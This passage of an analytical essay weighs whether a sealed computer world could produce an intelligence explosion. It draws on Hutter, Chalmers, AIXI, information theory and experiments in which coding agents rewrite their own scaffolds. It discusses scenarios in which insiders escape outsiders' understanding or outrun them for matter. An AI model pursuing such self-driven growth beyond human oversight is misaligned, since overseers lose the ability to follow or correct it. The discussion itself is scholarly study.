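Heylighen also supports his claim with physics and cybernetics. The second law of thermodynamics implies that an isolated physical system runs down to equilibrium and stops changing. The chemist Ilya Prigogine studied systems that avoid this because energy flows through them. For example, a pan of oil heated from below can form a regular pattern of circulating cells, which lasts only as long as the heating does. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby argued that any isolated machine with fixed rules ends up in some equilibrium and cannot change those rules from within.

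The thermodynamic part of this argument does not apply to Chalmers's sealed world. His keepers stop information from getting in, but the computer still takes electricity from the grid and heats the room, so, like the pan of oil, it is not physically isolated. If anything, Prigogine's work supports the other side, because it shows that order can arise in systems that receive energy but no instructions. The Earth is another such system. It exchanges very little matter with space and gets its energy mainly from sunlight, and eyes evolved here even though sunlight contains no plans for them.

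Ashby's argument is more relevant because it concerns rules rather than energy. A computer with a fixed amount of memory has a finite number of possible states. If it runs a deterministic program without input, it must eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself from then on. That repeating cycle is an attractor. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has about 10<sup>2,466</sup> possible states, so this guarantee has no practical meaning. It also leaves open how capable the program will be by the time it begins to repeat itself.

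### Artificial life

Experiments with artificial life, in which programs copy themselves, mutate and compete inside a computer, give Heylighen better evidence. One of the best known is Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Its organisms were short programs competing for memory and processor time. Parasites soon evolved that copied themselves by using other programs' instructions, followed by hosts that resisted the parasites and others that exploited them. Ray had designed none of these. But later variations were minor, and other simulations of evolution have tended to stall in the same way, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new forms for billions of years.

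Simulated evolution often levels off in artificial life experiments, but this doesn't show that isolation is the cause, because the simulated worlds were also tiny. An organism in Tierra had little to do except copy itself with little computation, and once it did that well, there was little left for selection to improve. A much richer simulation might level off far later, or not at all.

The attempt to reproduce evolution's endless novelty grew into a field called open-endedness. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces its development from artificial life to programs that use large language models. In some of these programs, the model proposes the mutations. Random changes usually break a program, whereas a model trained on human code suggests changes that a programmer might try. In others, the model judges which new results people would find interesting. Both methods use human knowledge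 to produce new ideas, so they do not contradict Heylighen's view that a simulation needs something from outside.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

When Heylighen wrote, there was little direct evidence about programs that improve their own code. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will improve its performance. In the symposium, he said it had made good progress toward an intelligence explosion. Chalmers was more cautious, because working versions lagged far behind the theory. In practice, it is nearly always impossible to prove that a change to a complicated program will help.

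Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system begins with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding software that gives the model its tools and instructions. In each round:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Another language model reads a record of one of the parent's failures and proposes an improvement.
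3. The parent edits a copy of its own scaffold to make the change.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks, and joins the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model inside the agents never changes, but the agents improved in other ways, such as by giving themselves more precise editing tools and learning to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The table shows results after 80 rounds on two benchmarks: SWE-bench, which consists of real problems from software projects, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. It also includes versions of the system with one feature removed.

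| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always builds on the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive works only on its own latest output, so it is the closest to the process Heylighen describes. It stalled almost at once. A bad change in one round made the next round harder. The archive let the full system go back to older agents, including poor ones whose descendants performed well. On SWE-bench, one ancestor of the best agent, from round 56, scored lower than its parent.

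When the starting agent made every change, the system's score on SWE-bench rose for a while and then flattened at 39%. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11 points, though the starting agent alone achieved nearly two thirds of the full gain. On all of Polyglot, including tasks the system had not used to select agents, the gain was smaller, from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues say it is an open question whether the system would have kept improving in a longer run. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

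Even a longer run could not have shown an explosion on these benchmarks, because no system can score above 100%. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026) prove in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* that if every round raises a score that has a fixed maximum, the gains must shrink towards zero. Plateaus at 23% and 39% are more informative than a plateau at 95% would be, because they leave much more room for improvement. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also claim that a system can improve without limit only if its gains stay above some fixed minimum. That is slightly too strong, because gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink towards zero, yet their total grows without limit.

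Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues had coding agents revise their attempts at 55 software problems over four rounds, and the gains soon dwindled. The amount of code changed declined similarly over the course of 401 real development sessions. But 9,395 sessions from before programmers had AI tools showed the same pattern, so it may be what happens when people or programs run out of things to fix. The agents were also revising their work rather than themselves. The researchers propose, but did not run, an experiment that would test the scaffold's effect directly by adding capabilities to it one at a time while keeping the model the same.

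### What the fixed model contributes

How far such a system can improve depends heavily on its language model. An earlier program, the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), improves other programs and then receives its own code to improve. *Dalek* (2026) reports that STOP's average performance rose over successive rounds with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent also benefited from a better model. It evolved with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and its score rose from 50.0% to 59.5% when the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet replaced that model, without further self-improvement. The newer model scored only 19.0% in the original scaffold, so combining the better scaffold with the better model worked better than using either alone. The evolved scaffold helped much less on Polyglot, where the best agent had evolved with a different model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that agent's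 scaffold raised the score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

Other systems of this kind have higher reported scores, but the scores aren't directly comparable. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that a Self-Improving Coding Agent went from 17% to 53% in 15 rounds on 50 SWE-bench problems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants instead of by its own score. This addresses a weakness of the Darwin Gödel Machine, which assumes that the agents that code best are also the best at improving themselves. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for the Huxley-Gödel Machine on 60 SWE-bench problems, and 78.3% for a more recent system on a set of the same size. These systems used different language models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from better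 self-improvement.

Some of the gains may be possible without self-improvement. *Dalek* cites an experiment that compared automatically improving the scaffold with letting an agent spend more computation on each problem. With equal budgets for computation and feedback, self-improvement was not consistently better, and its gains carried over only partly to new tasks.

### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite its agents but not the procedure for deciding what to improve. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) made that procedure part of the code the system can edit. This tests the assumption behind an intelligence explosion more directly, because the system can get better at improving itself as well as at its tasks.

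In coding, the new system did about as well as its predecessor, rising from 14% to 34% on the Polyglot subset after 80 rounds. It did better in other fields, where skill at the task does not help in rewriting code. After 100 rounds on judging which research papers a conference had accepted, it reached 71% accuracy on new papers. A version of the older system that people had adapted to the task by hand reached 59%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new system's score had started at zero only because its first agent gave answers in the wrong format.

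The system also learned methods that were useful for other tasks, such as recording the scores of successive versions and keeping notes on what had gone wrong. One note recorded that a change had made it accept nearly every paper. The researchers then gave the improved versions a new task, building graders for solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In 50 rounds they produced graders that scored 0.630, while the original version made no progress.

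The results of a longer experiment look more like a plateau. After 200 rounds, the full system reached 0.640 when it started with the improvers from the other fields and 0.610 when it started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. Learning how to improve had given the system a head start but had not clearly raised the level it eventually reached. Zhang and colleagues point out that gains get harder to make as scores rise, and they do not claim to have shown unbounded or self-accelerating improvement.

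None of these systems could retrain its language model, and people chose the tasks. Most also relied on outside scores to decide which changes to keep. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) proposes removing this source of outside feedback by having agents inspect their modifications and combine compatible ones. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper also suggests letting the system rewrite the program that trains its language model, but the experiments left this out because training takes so much computing power. AI companies use their models to help build the next ones. Anthropic reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, but its engineers still supply the goals, so that process is not isolated.

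## Why a sealed virtual world may only get faster

Heylighen doubts that a sealed computer could produce much, but Hutter assumes it could produce a great deal and asks whether the result would count as greater intelligence. He imagines a virtual world like Second Life, inhabited by copies of human minds or by other programs clever enough to design their successors. He calls such a world a "vorld", its inhabitants insiders, and the biological humans watching it outsiders. Hutter thinks this century may see a technological explosion that deserves to be called a singularity. He says it would necessarily bring an explosion of speed, but "not necessarily" one of intelligence.

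### The doubling argument

Hutter considers the argument for a speed explosion the most compelling reason to expect a singularity. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff published it in 1985, and Yudkowsky condensed it into a few lines in 1996. Each doubling of computing speed takes the AIs two years of their own time, but they run twice as fast after each one, so by an outside clock the doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … = 4 years. After ten doublings, the AIs have worked for 20 years and run 1,024 times as fast as when they started, and about a day and a half of the four outside years remains.

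Speed in this story follows the formula 4/(4 − t), where t is the number of years since the start. It is 1 at the beginning, 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. This growth is called hyperbolic and, unlike exponential growth, it reaches infinity on a particular date, here four years after the start. Hutter expects the laws of physics to prevent that, but he says today's computers are so far below the physical limits that a planet converted into the best possible computers would be a fair approximation of infinite speed.

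The argument covers computing speed but not intelligence, as people noticed early on. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied to Yudkowsky on an internet mailing list that "Computer power does not equal smartness." Another subscriber (1996) answered that power didn't have to equal smartness, because once computers had reached the human level, more speed would be enough. Yudkowsky (1998) later called the argument an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument", and said it left out, among other things, any increase in intelligence as opposed to speed.

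Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, but he thinks they would work well together. If each generation is twice as fast as the last and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four years.

### Ways to use more compute

In Hutter's analysis, whether anyone would notice an explosion depends on what the extra compute speeds up. The table gives his main cases, where an agent is a single inhabitant and its environment is everything it interacts with.

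| Case | From the inside | From the outside |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stays fixed | New inventions, art and fashions, but no faster computers. An intelligence explosion "seems implausible", even with better algorithms | The pace stays the same, so outsiders can keep following events |
| Everything speeds up equally | Nothing changes, except that the physical world, if visible, seems to slow down | Events become too fast to follow |
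| Only the agent speeds up | More time to think about each observation, but fewer observations | By the environment's clock, the agent makes more intelligent decisions |
| Only the environment speeds up | More information for each decision, but less time to think about it | By the environment's clock, the agent makes less intelligent decisions |
| More inhabitants, each at the old speed | No individual becomes more intelligent than its share of compute allows | Society invents things faster, and may or may not seem more intelligent as a whole |

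Insiders cannot detect a uniform speed-up because a faster computer goes through the same states of the virtual world in the same order. The computer calculates each state of the whole world from the one before, and an inhabitant's thoughts, her watch and the egg she is boiling are all parts of those states. Her watch therefore still shows four minutes when the egg is done. The keepers could stop the computer for a year between two ticks of the watch, and she would remember no gap. If she had a window onto the physical world, Hutter notes, the people there would seem to become slower but not dumber as her world sped up.

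A uniform speed-up makes whatever would have happened in the virtual world happen sooner, whether or not that includes a rise in intelligence. Suppose the inhabitants, at ordinary speed, would take a thousand years to design minds far better than their own. If a computer ran their world 365,000 times as fast, they would still experience a thousand years, but the people outside would have a superintelligence in a day. If the society would have stagnated instead, it would only stagnate sooner.

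Hutter gives little argument for his claim about fixed compute. The closest he comes is when he says that in a growing population, bounded compute keeps each individual's intelligence bounded, even with better algorithms. This is true, because a finite computer can run only finitely many programs, so there is a limit to how intelligent any of them can be. But that limit could be barely above the first inhabitants' intelligence or far above it. The same uncertainty weakened Heylighen's argument from fixed points.

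Hutter also sees no reason to assume that a society becomes more intelligent without limit as it grows. Ant colonies and beehives do seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, so one might regard a large virtual society as one mind. But he sees no clear connection between how many individuals take part in a decision and how intelligent the decision is.

Later in his paper, he considers the case that most favours an intelligence explosion, in which each inhabitant gets more and more compute and the inhabitants compete with one another. He expects evolutionary pressure would then make them more intelligent, until they come as close to perfect intelligence as their compute allows. So he claims that a virtual world could do more than get faster, but that faster computers don't guarantee it, and that a lot depends on who gets the extra compute and what they do with it.

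### What the outsiders would see

Hutter distinguishes an inward explosion, in which a fixed amount of matter turns into ever more efficient computers, from an outward one, in which computers of a fixed efficiency take over ever more matter. Outsiders could safely watch an inward explosion. At first they could record what the insiders did and study it in slow motion, though they would fall further behind. Eventually their equipment would be too slow to record it, and they could measure only coarse physical properties. The insiders could slow down to talk to outsiders, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Connecting brains to computers would help only temporarily, because the artificial part would do more and more of the thinking until the biological part was superfluous.

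Even a perfect recording might look like noise. A society has good reasons to compress its information, such as saving memory, and a perfectly compressed message looks like random digits, because any pattern could be used to shorten it further. For example, a page that repeats "ab" a thousand times can be shortened to an instruction to repeat it. Hutter suggests that a society might therefore look more and more like noise to outsiders as it became more intelligent.

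Hutter offers this only as a possibility, and it wouldn't make the insiders' intelligence any less real. A compressed film also looks like noise to anyone without the program that unpacks it. Outsiders could also judge the insiders' progress without reading their messages. In Hutter's scenario, the insiders send blueprints for better computers to factories in the physical world. Even without understanding how the computers worked, outsiders could see that each one was better than the last.

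Outsiders would easily notice an outward explosion, because the computers would compete with them for matter. Hutter thinks they could probably only flee, and not for long. The effect on them would be much the same whether the computers were intelligent or only fast.

Chalmers is more inclined than Hutter to think an explosion would be visible to outsiders. He expects even an inward explosion to have effects outside, and an outward one to involve at least a short period of contact with outsiders, "or alternatively, sudden death". He agrees with Hutter that outsiders are unlikely to observe the whole process.

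Hanson, who wrote for the same 2012 symposium as Hutter, rejects the idea in *Hutter on Singularity* that understanding between insiders and outsiders would suddenly become impossible. He argues that foragers living near farmers, and farmers living near industrial cities, also saw a society change faster than their own. That society became harder for them to understand the faster it changed, but there was no sharp boundary beyond which they couldn't understand it.

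This is a good objection to the word "impossible" for the early stages, when the insiders might run at ten times human speed and talking with them would be tiresome but possible. It is weaker for the later stages, because the historical comparison involves no difference in thinking speed. Foragers, farmers and city-dwellers had the same kind of brain running at the same speed, and a farmer's daughter could move to the city and learn a trade. If the insiders run a million times as fast as people, they wait nearly four months for a human who takes ten seconds to answer a question.

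### A mind that outruns its surroundings

Hutter comes closest to Heylighen when he considers speeding up only the agent or only the environment. Speeding up the environment has the same effect as slowing down the agent. In Hutter's example, a person held back by colleagues who respond slowly gets more done when they respond faster. But he expects a limit to how much information she can use, or even search through, with a fixed amount of compute.

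Speeding up the agent gives her more time to think about what she has observed. Hutter considers this reflection a key aspect of intelligence and expects it to improve her decisions. But the faster she thinks, the longer she seems to wait for new information about the world. To a mind that thinks a thousand times as fast as a person, hourly thermometer readings would seem to arrive about six weeks apart. Hutter suspects that there may be a limit to what she can do with so little information, though he finds this much less clear than the limit on how much a slow mind can absorb.

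She lacks observations here, and a body would help only by providing them. A virtual world can supply them as fast as she can think, since her surroundings are also software and can speed up with her. But they will be observations of the simulation. Through experiments she can learn the rules its designers gave it, but she cannot discover a particle they had never heard of, which may be why Hutter doubts that insiders could discover new physics. Hutter leaves open how much she could work out about the physical world by thinking harder about old observations of it.

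### Universal intelligence

Hutter asks whether an intelligence explosion has happened if neither insiders nor outsiders notice it. He compares this to asking whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody is there to hear it. He thinks defining intelligence is one way to make progress, and perhaps the only way.

The definition he prefers comes from earlier work with Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and summed up what the best had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then turned the sentence into a formula:

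Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

The agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
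- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. Only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1 count.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.
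- Σ adds up the results for every such environment that a computer could simulate.
- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

One simple environment has two buttons and rewards the agent whenever it presses a different button from last time. The rewards halve with every round, which keeps the total below 1. An agent that alternates collects all of them, while an agent that tracks only each button's average reward never finds the pattern. This environment counts heavily toward Υ because a short program describes it, so missing the pattern lowers an agent's Υ substantially. Chess takes a longer program and counts for less. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low Υ partly for this reason and partly because it could only play chess.

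The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter wanted to reward agents, on average, for expecting 10.

The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. On each turn it does the following:

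1. It considers every computable environment that is consistent with what has happened so far.
2. It gives more weight to the simpler ones.
3. It works out how much reward each possible course of action would bring in each of them.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected total.

Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every environment. The same problem affects the measure Υ. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) notes that a computer can approach the value of Υ but never finish calculating it, so practical tests have to approximate it.

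The definition partly supports Heylighen, since an agent that exchanges nothing with an environment achieves nothing and gets no credit for intelligence. But it does not distinguish physical environments from simulated ones. A virtual kitchen counts as much as a real kitchen of the same complexity, and the agent needs a channel for actions and observations but not a body. By this standard, the inhabitants of a sealed world could be extremely intelligent.

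### What an upper bound rules out

No agent can score higher on Υ than AIXI, so intelligence by this measure has a maximum. Hutter says that at face value this would rule out an intelligence explosion, but he explains why it may not.

In a virtual world where people only played tic-tac-toe, intelligence would reach a maximum. Anyone who learns the perfect strategy never loses, and nobody can do better, however fast they think. Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to follow every possible line of play to the end of the game and choose the best move, but the calculation is far too long for any computer that people could build. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter for a perfect chess player, but probably not for a perfect Go player. Chess programs can therefore keep improving for a very long time without reaching the maximum.

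Whether that improvement looks like an explosion depends on the scale. If a perfect player has intelligence I = 1 and the best program rises steadily from 0 to 1, there is no explosion. But if the same programs are scored by 1/(1 − I), a program at 0.9 scores 10, one at 0.99 scores 100, one at 0.999 scores 1,000, and the score goes to infinity as the program approaches perfect play. With four years as the unit of time, this is the same curve that computing speed follows in the doubling argument. An unlimited scale is natural for speed, because it counts operations per second. For chess, Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since an increase of 0.001 on that scale makes a program only a tiny bit more intelligent.

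Real chess programs raise the same problem. A post by Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy plots the ratings of chess programs since the 1980s in Elo, the usual rating system for players. Computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially, but the ratings rose linearly. If designing AI is like chess in this respect, according to the post, machine intelligence will grow only slightly faster than linearly and there will be no explosion.

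This assumes that Elo points are the right unit. A player with a 100-point lead can expect to win 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor. A lead of 400 points gives odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 gives 100 to 1. So a program whose rating rises linearly improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) defines the singularity as exponential growth of measured intelligence "in an appropriate and reasonable scale", but whether the chess record shows exponential growth depends on which scale is chosen.

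The distance between humans and the maximum matters more than whether a maximum exists. An intelligence explosion only has to go far beyond the human level, which is possible on a bounded scale if humans are low enough on it, but Hutter's "intelligence singularity", meaning infinite intelligence in finite time, needs an unbounded scale. A small gain near the maximum might also matter a great deal. An agent slightly closer to AIXI than its rivals might win everything, as fractions of a second decide many races, though Hutter admits that the analogy with sport is weak.

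He is unsure how close humans are to the maximum. Behaviour that people called irrational has often turned out to be sensible once somebody understood its goal, so humans may be better at achieving their goals than they look. He can't rule out that they are close to the maximum, but he doubts it, because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs more intelligent than worms, in ways that go beyond speed, and he sees no good reason for the series to end with us.

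Even if somebody found a way to measure Υ, that would not settle this. The length of a program depends on the computer it is written for, so K depends on the choice of reference machine. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected the choice among simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents. But in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that an unlucky choice makes even AIXI behave drastically badly, and concluded that intelligence in this sense is "entirely subjective". The gap between humans and the maximum therefore changes with the reference machine.

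*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by performance in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight those environments.

Besides, the maximum applies to an average over all environments, most of which are nothing like Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that agents which start with knowledge of Earth do better on Earth than AIXI, which starts with none. Nobody would want AIXI to drive their car, even though it would beat self-driving software in environments unrelated to driving. A system could therefore surpass AIXI at designing computers on Earth while scoring far below it on Υ. So the bound tells us very little about how far machines might surpass people at the tasks that would matter for an intelligence explosion.

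### Whether speed and intelligence come apart

Chalmers had little to add to most of Hutter's analysis, but he doubted that insiders would fail to notice an explosion. A speed-up is unlikely to be uniform in practice, so insiders can compare themselves with processes that still run at the old pace. Better algorithms will also produce qualitative differences that insiders can notice at any speed. For example, an inhabitant who could suddenly hold a 200-page proof in her head would notice the change, even if her watch had sped up as much as her thoughts.

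Chalmers's point about uneven speed does not apply if everything speeds up equally, and he grants that insiders might then detect nothing. His point about algorithms still applies in that case and is the stronger reply. Hutter's argument about uniform acceleration covers a world in which the same minds run on faster computers, but not one in which minds redesign themselves.

Chalmers also gives an example in which speed is hard to separate from intelligence, a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project. He had used the example against McDermott, who doubted that AI could ever far surpass humans, and he refers back to it when discussing Hutter. Chalmers says the being would be many levels beyond us, at least as far as a human is beyond a dog, if not as far as a human is beyond a mouse. He sets the threshold for superintelligence,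 or AI++, at the mouse comparison, so this falls slightly short, though he considers it close to a singularity.

Five years is about 158 million seconds, so a simulation of the project's scientists running 158 million times as fast could do their thinking in a second without having any ideas they didn't have. (The actual project also had to wait for factories to separate uranium, which faster thinking would not have sped up.) Chalmers stipulated in 2010 that speed alone does not count as greater intelligence, though it seems odd to deny that the simulated scientists would be more intelligent than we are. He now suggests separating improvements in speed from improvements in algorithms as far as possible, then stipulating which to call increases in intelligence.

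Υ includes such a stipulation. In the formula, the environment waits for the agent's move, however long it takes, so two agents that always choose the same actions have the same Υ even if one is a million times faster. *Universal Intelligence* defends leaving computing resources out of the definition by arguing that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human for having a smaller brain. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence per unit of compute as a separate quantity, which they call efficiency.

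If we ignore computing resources, a pocket calculator with enough memory would count as a perfect chess player, because the perfect strategy fits into a short program. But the Sun would burn out before the calculator made its first move, so it would lose any game with a clock. A good chess program on a faster computer can use the extra calculation to look further ahead, and often finds a better move rather than just the same move sooner. Hutter accepts that many algorithms turn extra compute into better results, but says that they usually level off on realistic learning problems.

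Hutter also infers that if progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware, if speed has nothing to do with intelligence, and if humans are truly intelligent, then human-level AI may still be far off. He calls these "a lot of ifs". The inference looks weaker now than it did in 2012, because researchers have since used faster hardware to train larger models that can do things the smaller ones could not, so for these models more compute has done more than speed up the same behaviour.

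The distinction between thinking faster and having better methods holds when the environment sets no deadline. In an exam without a time limit, a fast student gets no more marks than a slow one who uses the same methods. The distinction breaks down under a deadline, as in a negotiation, a market or a war, because a faster mind can consider more options before it has to act, and its opponents cannot tell whether it has better methods or more time. Hutter's own analysis also shows that, by the environment's clock, an agent that speeds up makes more intelligent decisions.

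His sceptical conclusion is therefore strongest for a sealed world in which everything speeds up together. The insiders all run faster than the people outside, but this makes no difference to anyone while the world stays sealed. Once the keepers start asking them questions, the insiders can spend years of their own time on each answer, though they still can't observe anything outside that the keepers don't tell them about.

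## How much thinking can replace observation

Hutter left open how much a fast mind could work out about the physical world by thinking harder about old observations. Information theory sets a limit on this, but a program can still learn much by working out the consequences of information it already has. Some writers overlook this when they use the limit to argue that a program without new observations can hardly improve itself.

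### Why processing adds no information

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, measured information in bits. One bit is what a person learns from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the average number of bits that Y reveals about X. Suppose somebody computes Z from Y without looking at X again. The data processing inequality then holds:

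I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

Processing data Y cannot add information about its source X. Anyone who has Y could compute the result Z herself, so Z contains no information about X that is not already in Y.

Suppose X is the number on a car's plate, Y is a blurred photograph of it and Z is the photograph after software has sharpened it. If a 3 and an 8 would have produced the same pixels in the blurred photograph, no software can determine from those pixels which one was on the car. A program that draws a crisp 8 is guessing, perhaps using information about other plates.

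A similar limit applies to single objects, such as one file or one program. It uses K(x), the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x, which Legg and Hutter used to weight environments. The first million digits of π have a low K because a short program can calculate them, while a million random digits need about 3.3 million bits. For any computable operation f,

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

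where c is a constant that does not depend on x. To output f(x), a program can first generate x and then apply f to it, and c covers the code that joins the two steps. If x is an AI's code and f is the instruction "run this until it outputs a successor", then K(f) is small and the successor's K can barely exceed the AI's own.

### The argument against closed self-improvement

In *Is there a model for RSI?*, Mahoney (2008) listed arguments for and against recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which a program gets better at improving itself. His first argument against it was that no program can output another of greater algorithmic complexity.

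On the same mailing list, Peter de Blanc showed that this isn't quite true. He imagined a machine that builds a copy of itself with the model number raised by one, and each copy does the same. This produces an endless series of different machines, but only finitely many machines are as simple as the original or simpler, so some copy must be more complex. The first such copy was built by a machine no more complex than the original, so that machine built something more complex than itself.

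However, complexity grows very slowly this way. Anyone who has a sealed program's first version and the number n can recreate the nth version by rerunning the process, so the nth version's K exceeds the first's by little more than the length of n in binary. After a million generations, the gain is about 20 bits, less than a computer uses to store three letters. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, reports that Mahoney proved a limit of this kind, and infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

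Yampolskiy also gives a shorter argument that doesn't use complexity. Suppose a program cannot solve some problem, then rewrites itself and solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. Mahoney similarly wrote that an agent able to produce a more intelligent one reliably "would already be that smart".

The mistake in this argument is to treat what a system can do eventually as what it can do in the time available. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator would be a perfect chess player because it could eventually compute the best moves. *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement*, a reply to a more recent version of the argument, makes the similar point that a machine may build only what it could already simulate, but the machine it builds can run much faster than the simulation.

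Yampolskiy's survey leaves open whether a program can improve itself in an isolated system, and in *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) he describes his overall conclusion as leaning towards a singularity.

### Complexity and ability

In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) accepts that a closed system cannot increase its K without a source of true randomness, but he denies that we can infer much about its intelligence from this. He imagines a program that simulates the evolution of 10<sup>44</sup> organisms, one estimate of the number that have ever lived on Earth, and then prints out the winner. However intricate the winner is, its K is hardly greater than the program's, because running the program again would reproduce it. Making a few million random changes to the organisms during the simulation would raise K sharply, but would probably harm the organisms.

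Mahoney's critics on the mailing list made the same point about hardware. Thomas McCabe agreed that the theorem is correct but said that a billion personal computers probably have a K not much higher than that of a single computer, though they can do far more work.

Yudkowsky also argues that observation helps little in learning mathematics. A sealed mind with unlimited memory could write out every sensory experience it might have within a given period, along with its reactions. If one of those experiences were seeing a brilliant proof written across the sky, the mind would find the proof without observing the real sky. Observing the real stars would tell it where in the universe it was, but would teach it hardly any mathematics that it couldn't learn from an equally large simulation.

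Sealed programs do face some mathematical limits. For example, none can solve the halting problem, which requires determining, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Yudkowsky replies that letting a program observe the outside world would not help. If a light in the sky happened to flash the right answers, a mind could not know they were right unless its makers had built it to trust the light.

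He assumes memory and time that no real computer has, and he concedes that a sealed mind running on a laptop might be more limited in practice. A real sealed AI would run out of time long before it had worked out all the consequences.

### What the axioms already settle

In 1644 the mathematician Marin Mersenne listed 2<sup>67</sup> − 1, which is 147,573,952,589,676,412,927, among the prime numbers. He was wrong, but nobody found its factors until 1903, when Frank Nelson Cole showed that it equals 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287. A number determines its factors, so by Shannon's measure anyone who knew this number already had all the information about them, and Cole's work added none.

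Much of mathematics is like this. The standard axioms fit on a page and imply Fermat's last theorem, which Fermat wrote down in about 1637, but Andrew Wiles did not publish a proof until 1995. If a theory of information implies that Cole and Wiles discovered nothing, it doesn't measure what people ordinarily mean by learning.

A logical discovery is a consequence worked out from information one already has, like Cole's. An empirical discovery answers a question that this information leaves open, such as how strongly a new alloy resists rust. The inequalities imply that a sealed system cannot make empirical discoveries about the world outside, but they do not establish when it will run out of logical ones.

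Designing better AI involves both logical and empirical questions. A sealed program can work out whether one sorting algorithm takes fewer steps than another, which is a logical question. Whether a transistor made of a new material will survive ten years of use is an empirical question. A sealed program could also test how well a learning algorithm handles written French if it had a large French library, by training the algorithm on part of the library and testing it on the rest. A program that had never seen any French would have to guess.

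### Information for an observer with limited time

In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) try to measure what an observer can learn from data in limited computing time. They note that the usual theories make it hard to explain where a game-playing program gets its knowledge if it starts with only the rules and a simple learning procedure.

Their measure starts with a way of compressing data in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns a probability to each possible dataset, and the second part identifies the actual data with the help of those probabilities. A better program is usually longer but makes the second part shorter. The observer may use only programs that finish within T steps, and picks the one with the smallest total length:

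P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)]

- X is the data, which the theory treats as random.
- |P| is the length of the program in bits.
- E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P(X)] is the average number of bits needed to identify the data once one has the program.
- S<sub>T</sub>(X) = |P*| is the epiplexity, the amount of structure that this observer can find in the data.
- H<sub>T</sub>(X) = E[log<sub>2</sub> 1/P*(X)] is the time-bounded entropy, the part that remains unpredictable to this observer.

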